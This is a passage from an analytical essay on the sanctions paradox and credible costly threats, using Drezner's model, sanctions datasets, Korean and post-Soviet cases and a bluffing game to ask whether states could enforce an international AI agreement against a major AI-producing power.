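# The Sanctions Paradox and the Credibility of Costly Threats Against Major Powers

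## Sanctions, threats and the states that produce AI

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid that one or more states impose on another to change what its government does. They range from a ban on a single product to a near-total embargo. Governments have used them since antiquity, and much more often since the Cold War ended. The UN Security Council voted for sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990 and twelve times in the decade or so after that, according to Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003).

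Sanctions are an awkward tool against a powerful state for two reasons. First, governments threaten them most readily against adversaries but win the most concessions from allies, the pattern that gives *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) its title. Second, sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them, so the target may reasonably doubt the threat. Both problems would matter a good deal if governments agreed on limits to artificial intelligence and one of the few states that supply the world's AI then broke the agreement.

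### Sender, target, demand, cost

Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat or act by a state or coalition (the sender) to disrupt economic exchange with another state (the target) unless the target gives in to a stated political demand. The disruption can be a trade ban, a boycott, a suspension of aid, a freeze on financial assets or a change in tariffs.

A measure that harms another state is coercive only if it comes with a demand. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) distinguishes coercion from a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to hold back its military and offers it nothing for changing course. Some of the best-known AI measures look like strategic embargoes. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that on 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered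 in China and other countries of concern from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Unless Washington names something Beijing could do to get the rule lifted, the rule is an embargo rather than an attempt at coercion, however much it hurts.

Each side's cost is what it loses compared with continuing to trade. If the target refuses to concede and the sender imposes sanctions, the two are in deadlock, and both keep losing for as long as it lasts. The sender may lose exports, face higher import prices and run into trouble with its own voters or legislature. Drezner's 2003 article cites an estimate that sanctions cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports.

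### Iraq and Israel

It would be natural to expect the target's losses to decide the outcome. Drezner opens his book with two cases that suggest otherwise.

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council imposed sanctions that all of Iraq's major trading partners observed. Drezner puts the damage at roughly half of Iraq's pre-war national product. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the standard dataset, gives a lower figure of 30 percent for the phase before the Gulf War. The coalition had international backing and a visible military threat. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably get Iraq out of Kuwait within one to two years. Iraq held all of Kuwait until an American-led army retook it.

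After the war the Council kept the sanctions and added new demands, including that Iraq disclose its weapons programmes, recognise the border with Kuwait and pay reparations. In 1999 Drezner saw no significant concession from the continued sanctions. His later article, *How not to sanction* (Drezner, 2022), is less severe. It cites evidence that the sanctions helped bring about weapons inspections and movement on the border, and that they kept Iraq from rebuilding its arsenal. It also reports that later surveys undercut the famous claim that sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children. Still, the sanctions did not get Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait in 1990.

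The other case began in late August 1991. Israel wanted American guarantees for $10 billion in loans, and the administration of George H. W. Bush delayed and then refused them until Israel stopped building new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. Washington acted alone, threatened no force and imposed a much smaller cost. The harm to the administration was mainly political, since Congress was reluctant and Bush angered one of the strongest lobbies in the country. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to yield and lost the election of June 1992. In August his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze new settlement building in return for the guarantees.

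Drezner argues that Israel conceded because it expected few future conflicts with the United States, so a concession did not seem likely to strengthen an enemy. The two cases offer some support for this explanation but can't establish it alone, because the demands also differed. A government can stop building houses more easily than it can surrender a country it has just conquered. In the 2007 dataset, sanctions seeking modest policy changes succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for those seeking major changes. Israel also conceded only after a change of government, although Drezner notes that officials on both sides blamed Shamir's defeat on his refusal. The two cases do show that a sender can inflict huge losses without winning any concession.

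### How often imposed sanctions work

The 1990 edition of the Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott study, which covered sanctions from the First World War onwards, was long the main reference point. It found a success rate of 34 percent overall and 24 percent for sanctions imposed after 1973. The study scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. A case can therefore count as a success when sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly achieved.

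Pape re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer and colleagues claimed among their 115 cases and accepted five, a rate that Drezner gives as 5 percent. The counts differ because they credit sanctions that helped, while Pape counts a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and nothing else, especially force, explains the concession better. He rejected eighteen cases that he thought force had settled, eight in which the target never made the concession, six that were trade disputes and three that he could not decide.

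Which number is better depends on the use. For a dispute with the United States or China, Pape's treatment of force seems right, because no coalition is likely to back its sanctions against a nuclear power with a threat of invasion. Cases in which an army or a coup decided the outcome are therefore weak evidence of what sanctions alone could do there. His exclusion of trade disputes is harder to accept for this purpose, since a dispute over AI rules could closely resemble a trade dispute.

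The fall after 1973 also needs a correction. The 2007 edition again found 34 percent (70 successes in 204 observations), and the rate for all senders together stayed close to one in three in each period after the Second World War. It was the American record that dropped, and most sharply where the United States acted alone:

| Period | All senders | United States, alone or with others | United States alone |
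|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–69 | 16 of 47 | 14 of 28 | 10 of 16 |
| 1970–89 | 23 of 75 | 13 of 54 | 8 of 41 |
| 1990–2000 | 24 of 66 | 17 of 50 | 2 of 11 |

Hufbauer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the relative decline of the American economy. After the war the United States was the major and sometimes the only supplier of critical goods, but later its targets could buy them elsewhere. In the 1980s they had given blunter advice, "Do not pick on someone your own size," which the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Economic Sanctions Found to Fail Often*.

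All these rates cover almost only sanctions that senders imposed, and leave out most threats that worked without being carried out. Morgan, Bapat and colleagues, in *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)*, expect the effective sanctions to be among those successful threats.

### Who produces AI

The lesson about alternative suppliers also applies to AI. A central AI producer is a state whose chips, chipmaking tools, computing capacity or models other states cannot quickly replace. Size alone doesn't make a state central. A buyer who loses a large oil exporter can usually turn to another, because oil from different producers is largely interchangeable. Making advanced AI chips takes a chain of specialised steps, some of which have only one serious supplier or a handful.

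| Step | Main supplier | Nearest substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, also AMD and Google) | China (Huawei) |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | South Korea (Samsung), United States (Intel), and China (SMIC) at a lower level |
| Lithography, the machines that print circuits on silicon | Netherlands (ASML, the only commercial seller of extreme-ultraviolet machines) | Japan (Nikon, Canon), for older processes |
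| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | United States (Micron) |
| Frontier models, the most capable AI systems | United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | China (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot) |

Models are probably the easiest part of the AI supply chain to replace, at least in part. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it after a cut-off. The United States is the only state with a leading or near-leading company at most steps in the chain, but its chip designers still depend on Taiwanese factories, which depend on Dutch lithography machines. China supplies the main alternative to American models, and it is building substitutes for much of the rest of the chain because other states have restricted its access.

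### Why cutting off a producer hurts the sender

A state is central when others can't quickly replace what it sells, so punishing it also hurts them. If a group of importing states responded to an American violation by refusing American chips and models, American companies would lose sales. But the importers' data centres would be limited to the hardware they already owned, their businesses would lose tools they relied on, and competitors in countries outside the group could buy the chips they had refused.

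Refusing to sell has the same problem. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines to Taiwan, ASML would lose one of its biggest customers. The world, including Dutch companies, would later run short of the chips those machines would have made, and American designers and Korean memory makers would lose business over a dispute they had no part in. The target could also retaliate by withholding what it supplies.

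According to *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025), sanctions work when senders can impose costs while bearing their own, when they can credibly promise to lift the measures once the target complies, and when the target has few other markets or technologies to turn to. The cost condition is hard to meet against a central AI producer. The condition on alternatives is partly met, because no producer controls every step of production and each is vulnerable at the steps it lacks.

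Still, a high cost does not rule sanctions out. In the 2007 dataset, the senders' own cost in the first phase of the Iraq sanctions scores 4 on an index where the averages for groups of American cases run from 1.4 to 2.1, yet the coalition imposed the sanctions anyway. Whether a sender accepts such a cost depends on what it thinks it would lose by doing nothing.

The states that produce AI have begun to organise. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to coordinate against economic coercion, according to Tseng. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds, citing the Financial Times, that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission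 were expected to follow within a week. Taiwan did not sign. The pact somewhat complicates efforts to hold the United States to an AI agreement, since several of the states whose participation would matter most have just joined its supply-chain coalition.

### Is there an agreement to enforce?

No international AI agreement with a sanctions clause appears to be in force in December 2026. A News's account of the San Francisco Declaration mentions shared aims and working groups but no penalty for a signatory that departs from it. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on reports to a conference of its parties and includes no trade or financial penalties.

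The rest is at the proposal stage. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urge governments to start the legal work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission was still only looking towards a global deal in late November. Verification would show the parties that someone had broken the rules, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

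### The question

Drezner's 2003 article describes the sequence common to most theories of economic coercion. The sender threatens to disrupt trade unless the target meets a demand. If the target refuses, the sender either imposes the sanctions or backs down. For an AI agreement, the target is a central AI producer that has broken the rules, and the senders are the other parties. The question is whether the senders would rather bear the cost of sanctions than let the violation go, and whether the target believes they would.

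A target can misjudge whether a sender is willing to bear the cost of sanctions. If it doubts a sender that is willing, the two end up in a costly deadlock that might have been avoided had the target believed the threat. Senders that are unwilling may still get their way for years, until a target calls their bluff.

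## Why sanctions are used most against adversaries and work best on allies

Drezner explains the sanctions paradox by what a deadlock would cost the government threatening sanctions and the government it threatens, and by how many disputes the two states expect to have with each other in future. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) presents this explanation as a game. His book of the following year tests it with statistics and against Russia's dealings with its neighbours and the two Koreas.

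### What each government weighs

Drezner assumes that each government acts as a single decision-maker and picks the outcome it prefers, given what it expects the other to do. In his model, lobbies, ministries and elections affect decisions only by changing the government's costs. Morgan and Kobayashi, in *Talking to the Hand*, describe this kind of bargaining as the dominant view of sanctions among researchers.

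Deadlock hurts both sides. If the target concedes, it gives something up, but the sender loses nothing because it never has to impose the sanctions. If the sender does nothing, or threatens sanctions and then backs down, the target keeps what it has.

Expecting further conflict changes how the two governments see these losses. Each cares about relative gains, meaning how it does compared with the other side, as well as absolute gains. Friendly governments have little reason to make that comparison. A government that expects to face the same opponent again over another issue has to ask whether the opponent could use today's concession against it. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) gives examples in which a sender obtains a military base and later uses it to threaten the target's territory, or demands political liberalisation and later exploits the resulting divisions. The same worry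 can stop a state from granting favours, as when France refused to lend money to Germany before the First World War for fear of strengthening it.

Reputation adds to this effect, because a target that yields once may look easy to pressure in the next dispute. Conceding to an adversary therefore gives that adversary leverage in addition to the concession itself.

Drezner treats conflict expectations as already set when a dispute begins. He measures them by alignment, reasoning that allies expect few conflicts with each other and adversaries expect many.

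### When senders threaten and how much targets concede

In Drezner's account, a sender attempts coercion when it prefers deadlock to dropping the matter. The sender needs a specific demand, the target must stand to lose more than the sender, and the sender must expect enough future conflict to accept its own losses. A sender partly gains when an adversary loses, so it will accept sizeable losses of its own to sanction that adversary. Against an ally, it needs a measure that does great harm to the ally and little to itself.

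The size of the concession depends on how deadlock compares with giving in. The more the target would lose in deadlock, the more it will concede, and the more the sender would lose, the less. Conflict expectations shrink the concession because they make giving in more painful. Drezner puts the combinations in a table with four cells:

| | Few expected conflicts (allies) | Many expected conflicts (adversaries) |
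|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only a little more than the sender | No attempt | Minor concessions |

When two states expect conflict, the sender is more willing to threaten sanctions and the target is less willing to concede. The paradox is that senders make most of their threats against adversaries, from whom they gain least. They win their largest concessions from allies, when they care least about relative gains.

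*A model of economic coercion* (2010), the publisher's online summary of the book's second chapter, reverses one of these effects, with sanctions becoming less likely and less useful as the target's losses grow. This looks like a mistake, because it contradicts the book's introduction and would mean that a target concedes less the more a sender can hurt it.

### A worked example

Suppose each government scores an outcome by taking the change in its own position and subtracting k times the change in the other's, where k represents conflict expectations. A government with k = 0 ignores how the other side does, and one with k = 1 minds the other's gain as much as an equal loss of its own. Let k be 0.2 between allies and 0.8 between adversaries. Deadlock costs the target 100 and the sender either 10 or 70. These numbers and the formulas below are invented for illustration. Drezner derives his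 own algebra from a game tree.

If the sender does nothing, its score is 0. In deadlock it loses its own cost, C, but counts k times the target's loss in its favour, so its score is k × 100 − C. It therefore attempts coercion if

k × 100 > C.

The target's score in deadlock is −100 + k × C. If instead it concedes something worth x, it loses x and the sender gains x, so its score is −x − kx, or −(1 + k)x. It prefers conceding as long as that score is no worse than deadlock, which makes the largest concession

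x = (100 − k × C) / (1 + k).

| Sender's cost | Allies (k = 0.2) | Adversaries (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Attempt, since 20 > 10. Largest concession 82 | Attempt, since 80 > 10. Largest concession 51 |
| 70 | No attempt, since 20 < 70 | Attempt, since 80 > 70. Largest concession 24 |

The results fall in the same order as Drezner's four cells. As he argues, a higher cost to the sender makes an attempt less likely and the concession smaller, while a higher cost to the target does the opposite. Because k is below 1, a sender in the example attempts coercion only if the target would lose more than the sender would, as Drezner also requires.

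The example fits Drezner's argument less closely on the effect of extra harm. Each additional unit of harm to the target raises the largest concession by 0.83 units for an ally and 0.56 for an adversary, whereas Drezner makes the stronger claim that more harm to an adversary barely increases what it will concede. The example also combines material leverage and reputation in a single number, although one can change without the other.

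For any k below 1, both governments could do at least as well by settling as by staying in deadlock. Against an adversary, when sanctions cost the sender only 10, the sender scores deadlock at 70 (0.8 × 100 − 10) but a concession of 51 at 92 (1.8 × 51.1). Deadlock therefore requires something more, such as a mistake about what the other side will accept or a demand that cannot be divided. If the sender insists on something worth 60, an ally gives in because it will concede up to 82, while an adversary refuses because it will concede only up to 51. Drezner likewise expects long deadlocks between adversaries when the demand is not negotiable, and he advises senders to ask adversaries for less.

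The example gives both governments the same k, but their expectations of conflict can differ. Suppose the sender sees the target as a future rival (k = 0.8), while the target sees the sender as a friend (k = 0.2). The sender then accepts a cost of 70, and the target will concede up to 72, compared with 24 if it also expected frequent conflict. A sender therefore does best when it expects frequent conflict and its target does not. This situation is unlikely to last, because a target treated this way will probably come to expect more conflict.

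The case of allies with a small gap in costs matters most for an AI agreement. If the United States broke the rules, many of the states best placed to punish it would be its allies, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They expect few political clashes with Washington, and losing access to American chips and models would hurt them badly. By Drezner's reasoning, most of them would never threaten sanctions. If China broke the rules, the United States would readily threaten sanctions but gain few concessions.

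Drezner's example of a sender giving way to allies is the American effort to punish foreign firms for trading with countries that Washington had sanctioned. The firms often complied. But when Canada or the West European governments treated the measures as an attack on their sovereignty and a trade war became possible, the likely cost to the United States rose and it backed down. The Clinton administration reached a deal with the European Union not to apply the Helms–Burton Act, which targeted companies doing business in Cuba. Allies in this position have an incentive to escalate the dispute, because doing so makes the sender retreat.

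The example leaves out the direct benefits that sanctions might have for the sender. A government that thought a chip embargo would slow down a dangerous AI project might impose it on an ally even though k × 100 was less than the government's own cost.

### The statistical evidence

Drezner's statistical chapter examines when senders use coercion, how much targets concede and how long sanctions last. He tested two versions each of the coercion condition and the concession function, and he reports strong support for the model in both the article and the book.

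The prediction about allies is hard to test directly because data on coercion attempts leave out threats that governments considered but did not make. If it is right, though, attempts against allies should cluster where the target would lose far more than the sender. The book reports the distribution of this difference in losses alongside its tests of the coercion condition. Outcomes pose a similar problem because, as Drezner argues in his 2003 article, a threat that works can leave no imposed sanctions to record.

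He also tested two rival explanations. The first is that governments impose sanctions because their voters want them to do something. He found that this could not explain when senders turned to coercion, though it explained outcomes somewhat better. The second is that sanctions work as signals, so a sender that accepts heavy losses shows that it is serious and should win more. He predicted the opposite, that a sender's losses reduce the concession. He found that signalling could not explain why some targets conceded more than others. He also found that a sender did not need other countries' cooperation to succeed.

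A separate count in Drezner's article on inducements gives some idea of whom the United States chose to coerce. It uses John Sislin's list of 191 attempts between 1950 and 1992 to influence other governments through American aid, either by offering it or by threatening to cut it:

| Government receiving the offer or threat | Threats | Offers | Share that were threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a democracy | 102 | 38 | 73% |
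| Democracy | 21 | 30 | 41% |

Drezner attributes the difference to trust, since democracies can more easily make promises that others believe. The figures would also fit his conflict expectations model if the democracies were mostly American allies. Because governments are grouped by regime type and not by alliance, the figures can't show which explanation is right.

*The Hegemon's Purse* (Hafner-Burton and Montgomery 2008) concluded that there was "no economic peace between democracies". It used a better method and sample to redo an analysis by Cox and Drury, covering 1978 to 2000, which had found that democracies impose more sanctions than other states but fewer on one another. The new result doesn't contradict Drezner, whose claim concerns expected conflict, but it means that a general reluctance among democracies to sanction one another can't count as support for him.

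### Russia and fourteen neighbours

The break-up of the Soviet Union let Drezner test his model under conditions closer to an experiment. Russia had economic leverage over all fourteen of the other new states, which depended on it to differing degrees for trade, energy and credit. It made the same formal demands of each, but their concessions varied. For each state, Drezner recorded Russia's attempts at coercion and what the government conceded, then compared the results with the model's predictions.

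Russia coerced its adversaries more often than its allies and accepted higher costs when coercing adversaries, but its allies conceded far more. Drezner also ran a Boolean analysis, which codes whether each case meets a few conditions and finds the combination that separates the successes from the rest. He found that significant concessions occurred when, and only when, the neighbour did not expect frequent conflict with Russia and there was no military threat.

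On the second condition, Drezner found that threats of force alone did little and that only the actual use of regular forces made a difference. This is surprising, because one might expect a military threat to help.

Russia also publicized its pressure on adversaries more than its pressure on allies. Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television, and Moscow made similar announcements about the Baltic states. It said much less about its pressure on Belarus and the Central Asian states, which in Drezner's account worked far better, and those governments mostly did not complain in public. News coverage would therefore have shown mainly the failures.

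I expect critics to press hardest on the coding. Drezner analyzes fourteen states with a Boolean method that he warns is highly vulnerable to measurement error and oversensitive to outliers. Coding a state as friendly to Russia may also measure something other than its expectations. A government that felt close to Moscow probably minded closer ties less, so it could have conceded more because it disliked the demand less. The two explanations are hard to separate with these cases, although they predict different responses when a friendly government receives a demand it truly dislikes.

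### South Korea and North Korea

The Korean cases come closer to that, because South Korea wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to hide a weapons programme from its main ally. It started the programme after President Nixon began withdrawing American troops in the early 1970s, and American intelligence detected it in 1975. The key purchase was a French plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. North Korea refused to let international inspectors into suspect sites, then announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington wanted both governments to give up their weapons programmes.

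| | South Korea, 1975–76 | North Korea, 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the United States | Ally | Adversary |
| What the United States threatened | Loss of export loans and guarantees worth $502 million, reactor sales, export licences and military aid | Sanctions by the United States, Japan and South Korea, and if possible the UN Security Council |
| Drezner's estimate of the target's cost | 3.4% of national product | 3.6% if Japan alone took part, 4.5% with South Korea, nearly 7% if missile sales also stopped |
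| Result | Cancelled the plant in January 1976 | Held out, then signed a deal in October 1994 that included reactors and fuel |

South Korea gave in within about six months of the start of talks. It had asked for $1.5 billion in loans to strengthen its conventional forces. Washington could have offered the loans in exchange for ending the nuclear programme, but the Ford administration refused the request and relied on threats. Seoul later declined to discuss the pressure in public, for fear of disrupting the alliance.

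North Korea faced sanctions that would have hurt it at least as much by these estimates, but it refused. Drezner argues that it feared how the United States would use a concession, since inspectors could have brought back information about North Korean defences. He thinks the fear was plausible because the United States later used intelligence from UN inspections in Iraq to plan air strikes there. There are signs that North Korea would have made some concessions, but the United States was preparing for a 1995 conference on renewing the treaty and felt it needed full compliance. This matches the worked example in which an adversary would concede 51 and the sender insists on 60.

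The United States then turned to inducements. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea would dismantle its existing reactors and accept full inspections. In return, it would receive two light-water reactors, fuel oil while they were being built, and fewer barriers to trade and diplomatic contact. The inducements would cost about $5 billion, with Japan and South Korea paying a large part. Drezner expects a sender to threaten an adversary before offering inducements, because a threat costs the sender more when it fails, while an offer costs more when it succeeds. The sender also hesitates to enrich a state with which it expects further conflict. By the end of 1998, the United States had held back fuel and kept its trade barriers, and North Korea was threatening to restart its nuclear programme.

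The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflict expectations, because the two cases also differed in other ways. Some of those differences favour a simpler explanation.

The estimate of 3.4 percent leaves out most of what South Korea stood to lose. Drezner notes that losing American nuclear technology would also have wrecked its plan to replace imported oil. More importantly, in December 1975 the American ambassador asked a senior official whether Seoul was ready to jeopardise its "vital partnership with the United States", including in security matters. South Korea's foreign minister had called the defence treaty with Washington the mainstay of his country's security. Because South Korea faced a threat from North Korea, the cost of deadlock with the United States could have been enormous. South Korea may have conceded because its ally could take away so much, regardless of what either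 side expected about future disputes. In the worked example, the target's cost would then be much higher than 100, and k could have any value.

Sanctions also carried different costs for the United States in the two cases. It could cut off loans to South Korea at little expense. North Korea, however, said that sanctions would be equivalent to war, and the commander of American forces in Korea estimated that a ground war would cost the United States $100 billion and kill 80,000 to 100,000 of its soldiers. The United States also had no trade with or aid to North Korea to withhold, so it needed other governments to join in, and they wanted to negotiate first. These obstacles would have made it hard to coerce any country.

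The simpler explanation, based on dependence, overlaps with Drezner's, based on expected conflict. States tend to build up dependence on allies and avoid it with adversaries, because they expect adversaries to exploit it. Expected conflict could therefore explain why senders have so little leverage over their enemies. The two explanations still lead to different practical advice. If dependence decides the outcome, a sender could win large concessions from an adversary with few alternatives, but if fear of future conflict decides it, the adversary will resist even then. The 1990 sanctions on Iraq favour Drezner's explanation, since Iraq lost a huge share of its output and still did not leave Kuwait, though the demand was also unusually hard to meet.

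### Whether expectations stay fixed

Drezner acknowledges that sanctions may change what two states expect of each other, and that modeling this would require a longer game. This seems to have happened in the post-Soviet cases, where he reports that Russia alienated many of its former allies by exploiting its leverage over them.

Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied Drezner's model to the same fourteen states in the 2000s. Russia still used economic pressure often, but its sanctions were considerably less effective than in the 1990s, and the model's predictions were less accurate. Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's early successes had made many of its neighbours want to diversify their trade and energy supplies. They think a less aggressive Russia might have done better in the long run.

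If an adversary in the worked example diversifies its suppliers and its cost of deadlock falls from 100 to 60, a sender with a cost of 10 can extract at most 29 instead of 51, and a sender with a cost of 70 no longer attempts coercion. If a friendly target comes to see the sender as a threat, its k also rises. With a sender's cost of 10, a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the largest concession from 82 to 51, even if the target finds no new suppliers.

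Less dependence may also make war more likely. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) fits a trade model that includes diplomacy and war to Russia and Ukraine. It estimates that Ukraine's decoupling from Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to a war but made conflict more likely. This estimate comes from a calibrated model and concerns Ukraine's own withdrawal from trade more than a sanctions threat. Still, it suggests that k can depend on how much two states trade, which Drezner's model rules out by assumption. A coalition that cut itself off from a central AI producer might find later disputes harder to settle.

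### Whether alignment is a good measure

Alignment is a convenient proxy for expectations because alliances and long rivalries are visible, while expectations can't be observed directly. Drezner considers it satisfactory for formal allies and enduring rivals, but warns that for other pairs of states, a researcher could end up choosing codes to fit the outcomes. India, for example, would be difficult to code because it is neither a formal ally nor an enduring rival of the United States. An analyst who already knew that India had conceded to American pressure might be tempted to code it as a friend.

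Alliances are also a better measure of expected military conflict than of expected commercial disputes. Two governments can rely on each other in war and still expect constant arguments over subsidies, tariffs and the regulation of technology companies. In a dispute over AI rules, those expectations might matter more than the treaty. Drezner's logic allows a researcher to measure them, for instance by counting past trade disputes, but his tests rely on alignment.

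### After the Cold War

Most of Drezner's statistical observations come from the Cold War, and he concedes that the division into two blocs may have affected the results in ways he couldn't detect. An American ally in 1960 had few other places to go for protection, while an American adversary could often turn to Moscow. Both facts would produce the pattern he found even if states had no concern for relative gains. His Russian cases date from the 1990s, which reduces this problem, but he described their outcomes as provisional.

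Drezner counted 116 sanctions cases in the 1990 dataset of Hufbauer and colleagues. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 from 1950 to 2023, and one version of the data is arranged by pairs of countries. That would make it much easier to compare sanctions between allies with sanctions between adversaries before and after 1990.

*Using the Carrot as the Stick* covers 192 American sanctions threats made for political reasons between 1960 and 2010. It follows each threat year by year until the target concedes, the United States backs down or the United States imposes sanctions. Targets that received more American foreign aid were more likely to concede before sanctions were imposed, but the United States was also more likely to sanction them if they refused. Both effects were stronger when Washington publicly threatened to cut the aid.

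The first finding fits the paradox to the extent that aid recipients tend to be friends. The second complicates the idea that senders are reluctant to coerce their friends. Drezner's model can accommodate it, because he expects senders to threaten an ally only when they would lose little and the ally would lose a lot. Cutting aid can meet that condition, since it saves the sender money and may hurt the recipient badly. Of the 103 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions, 80 involved aid cuts. So the reluctance may come more from how rarely a sender finds a measure this cheap than from friendship. The parties to an AI agreement would have no such measure against the United States or China, because neither depends on their aid.

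## When a threat that hurts the sender is believable

In Drezner's model, a sender attempts coercion only if it prefers deadlock to dropping the matter, so every threat is genuine. A real target has to consider that the sender may be bluffing and will back down if the target refuses. In 2004 the political scientists Lacy and Niou published a game that includes this uncertainty. The sender knows whether it would impose the sanctions and the target knows whether it could live with them, but each has to guess about the other.

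### Four moves

The game starts with the usual three moves. The sender makes a threat, the target complies or refuses, and if the target refuses, the sender imposes the sanctions or backs down. The game adds a fourth move, in which a target under sanctions gives in or holds out.

At the third move, once the target has refused, a resolute sender prefers imposing sanctions to backing down, while an irresolute sender prefers backing down. At the last move, a compliant target would give in to sanctions, while a resilient one would rather live with them. Let p be the target's estimate of the chance that the sender is resolute, and q the sender's estimate of the chance that the target is resilient. Because an irresolute sender always backs down after a refusal, p is also the target's estimate of the chance that refusing will lead to sanctions.

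A resilient target refuses at the second move whatever it believes about the sender, because even real sanctions would not make it concede. Threats can therefore work only on compliant targets, which would concede under sanctions. Even a compliant target may refuse a threat if it thinks the sender is bluffing.

This explains the game's best-known result. If sanctions would work on a target, a believable threat of them usually works too, so the sender seldom has to impose them. Targets that still refuse at the third move are mostly those that sanctions won't change, which affects how to interpret statistics on imposed sanctions. Even so, Lacy and Niou conclude that senders must sometimes impose sanctions after a threat has failed.

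### The running example

The numbers below are invented. They are separate from the earlier ones for allies and adversaries, and they leave out conflict expectations.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| What the target's compliance is worth to the sender (the sender's stake) | 100 |
| Chance that sanctions, once imposed, bring compliance | 0.2 |
| What backing down costs the sender | 10 |
| What imposing sanctions costs the sender | 40 |
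| What complying costs the target (the target's stake) | 60 |
| What the target loses in all if the sender imposes sanctions | 100 |

Suppose the sender has made its threat and the target has refused. Imposing sanctions gives the sender an expected result of 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20. Backing down gives it −10, so it backs down. Put as a general test, a threat is genuine if

chance of success × sender's stake + cost of backing down > cost of sanctions.

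Here the left side is 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30, which is below 40, so the threat is empty.

The target loses 60 for certain if it complies and an expected p × 100 if it refuses, so it concedes only if p is above 0.6. For a target that eventually gives in, the 100 can be read as the 60 it gives away plus 40 of damage it suffers first.

The sender's costs affect the target's decision only through p, the probability the target assigns to the sender carrying out the threat. If the target knew all the sender's costs and gains, it would set p at zero and refuse, even though the sender could do it great harm. A group of states that could badly hurt a central AI producer, but would hurt themselves nearly as much, is in roughly this position.

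The example keeps the chance that sanctions succeed at 0.2 after a refusal, which is a generous assumption. A target that took the threat seriously and refused anyway is probably resilient, so the sender should lower its estimate.

### When a bluff pays

The target usually doesn't know the sender's numbers, and so an irresolute sender may try its luck. A bluff gains 100 if the target complies and loses 10 if it refuses. It breaks even when the chance of compliance is 10/(100 + 10), or one in eleven. More generally, an irresolute sender bluffs if it thinks the chance of compliance is higher than

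cost of backing down / (sender's stake + cost of backing down).

How often targets comply depends in turn on how often senders bluff. These numbers allow three kinds of equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In a group of 100 governments in the sender's position, some would be resolute and some not, and targets couldn't tell them apart.

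Suppose first that 70 of them are resolute. All 100 make the threat. The target puts the chance of sanctions at 0.7, which is above 0.6, so a compliant target gives in and the 30 bluffers benefit. Only resilient targets refuse, so every sanction the resolute governments impose fails.

Suppose that only 30 of the 100 governments are resolute. If all 100 made the threat, the target would put the chance of sanctions at 0.3 and refuse, and each bluffer would lose 10. If none of the 70 irresolute governments bluffed, compliant targets would give in to every threat, and bluffing would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, 20 of the 70 bluff. Of the 50 threats made, 30 are then genuine, so the chance of sanctions is 0.6 and a compliant target is indifferent between conceding and refusing. It concedes just often enough for one threat in eleven to succeed, which lets the bluffers break even. Some compliant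 targets refuse because they take the threat for a bluff, but the sender turns out to be resolute, and they concede after 40 of needless damage.

In the third kind of equilibrium, fewer than one target in eleven is compliant (q is above 10/11). Bluffing then leaves a sender worse off on average, even if every compliant target gives in. Only resolute senders make threats, so targets can believe them, but targets rarely give in.

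| Situation | Who threatens | Compliant target's response | Sanctions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| p above 0.6 | Everyone | Concedes | Always fail |
| p below 0.6 | All resolute senders and some bluffers | Sometimes concedes | Occasionally succeed |
| q above 10/11 | Resolute senders only | Concedes | Always fail |

Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if there are resolute senders a bluffer can be mistaken for, enough targets comply, and backing down does the bluffer little harm. If backing down lost the bluffer 50 instead of 10, it would need a one-in-three chance of compliance.

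Being able to do more damage makes a sender's threats more effective, but also gives it more reason to make empty ones. If sanctions would cost the target 150 in all, a compliant target concedes once p reaches 0.4. With 30 resolute governments, 45 others can then bluff before targets stop giving in, up from 20.

### The threat to China's trade status

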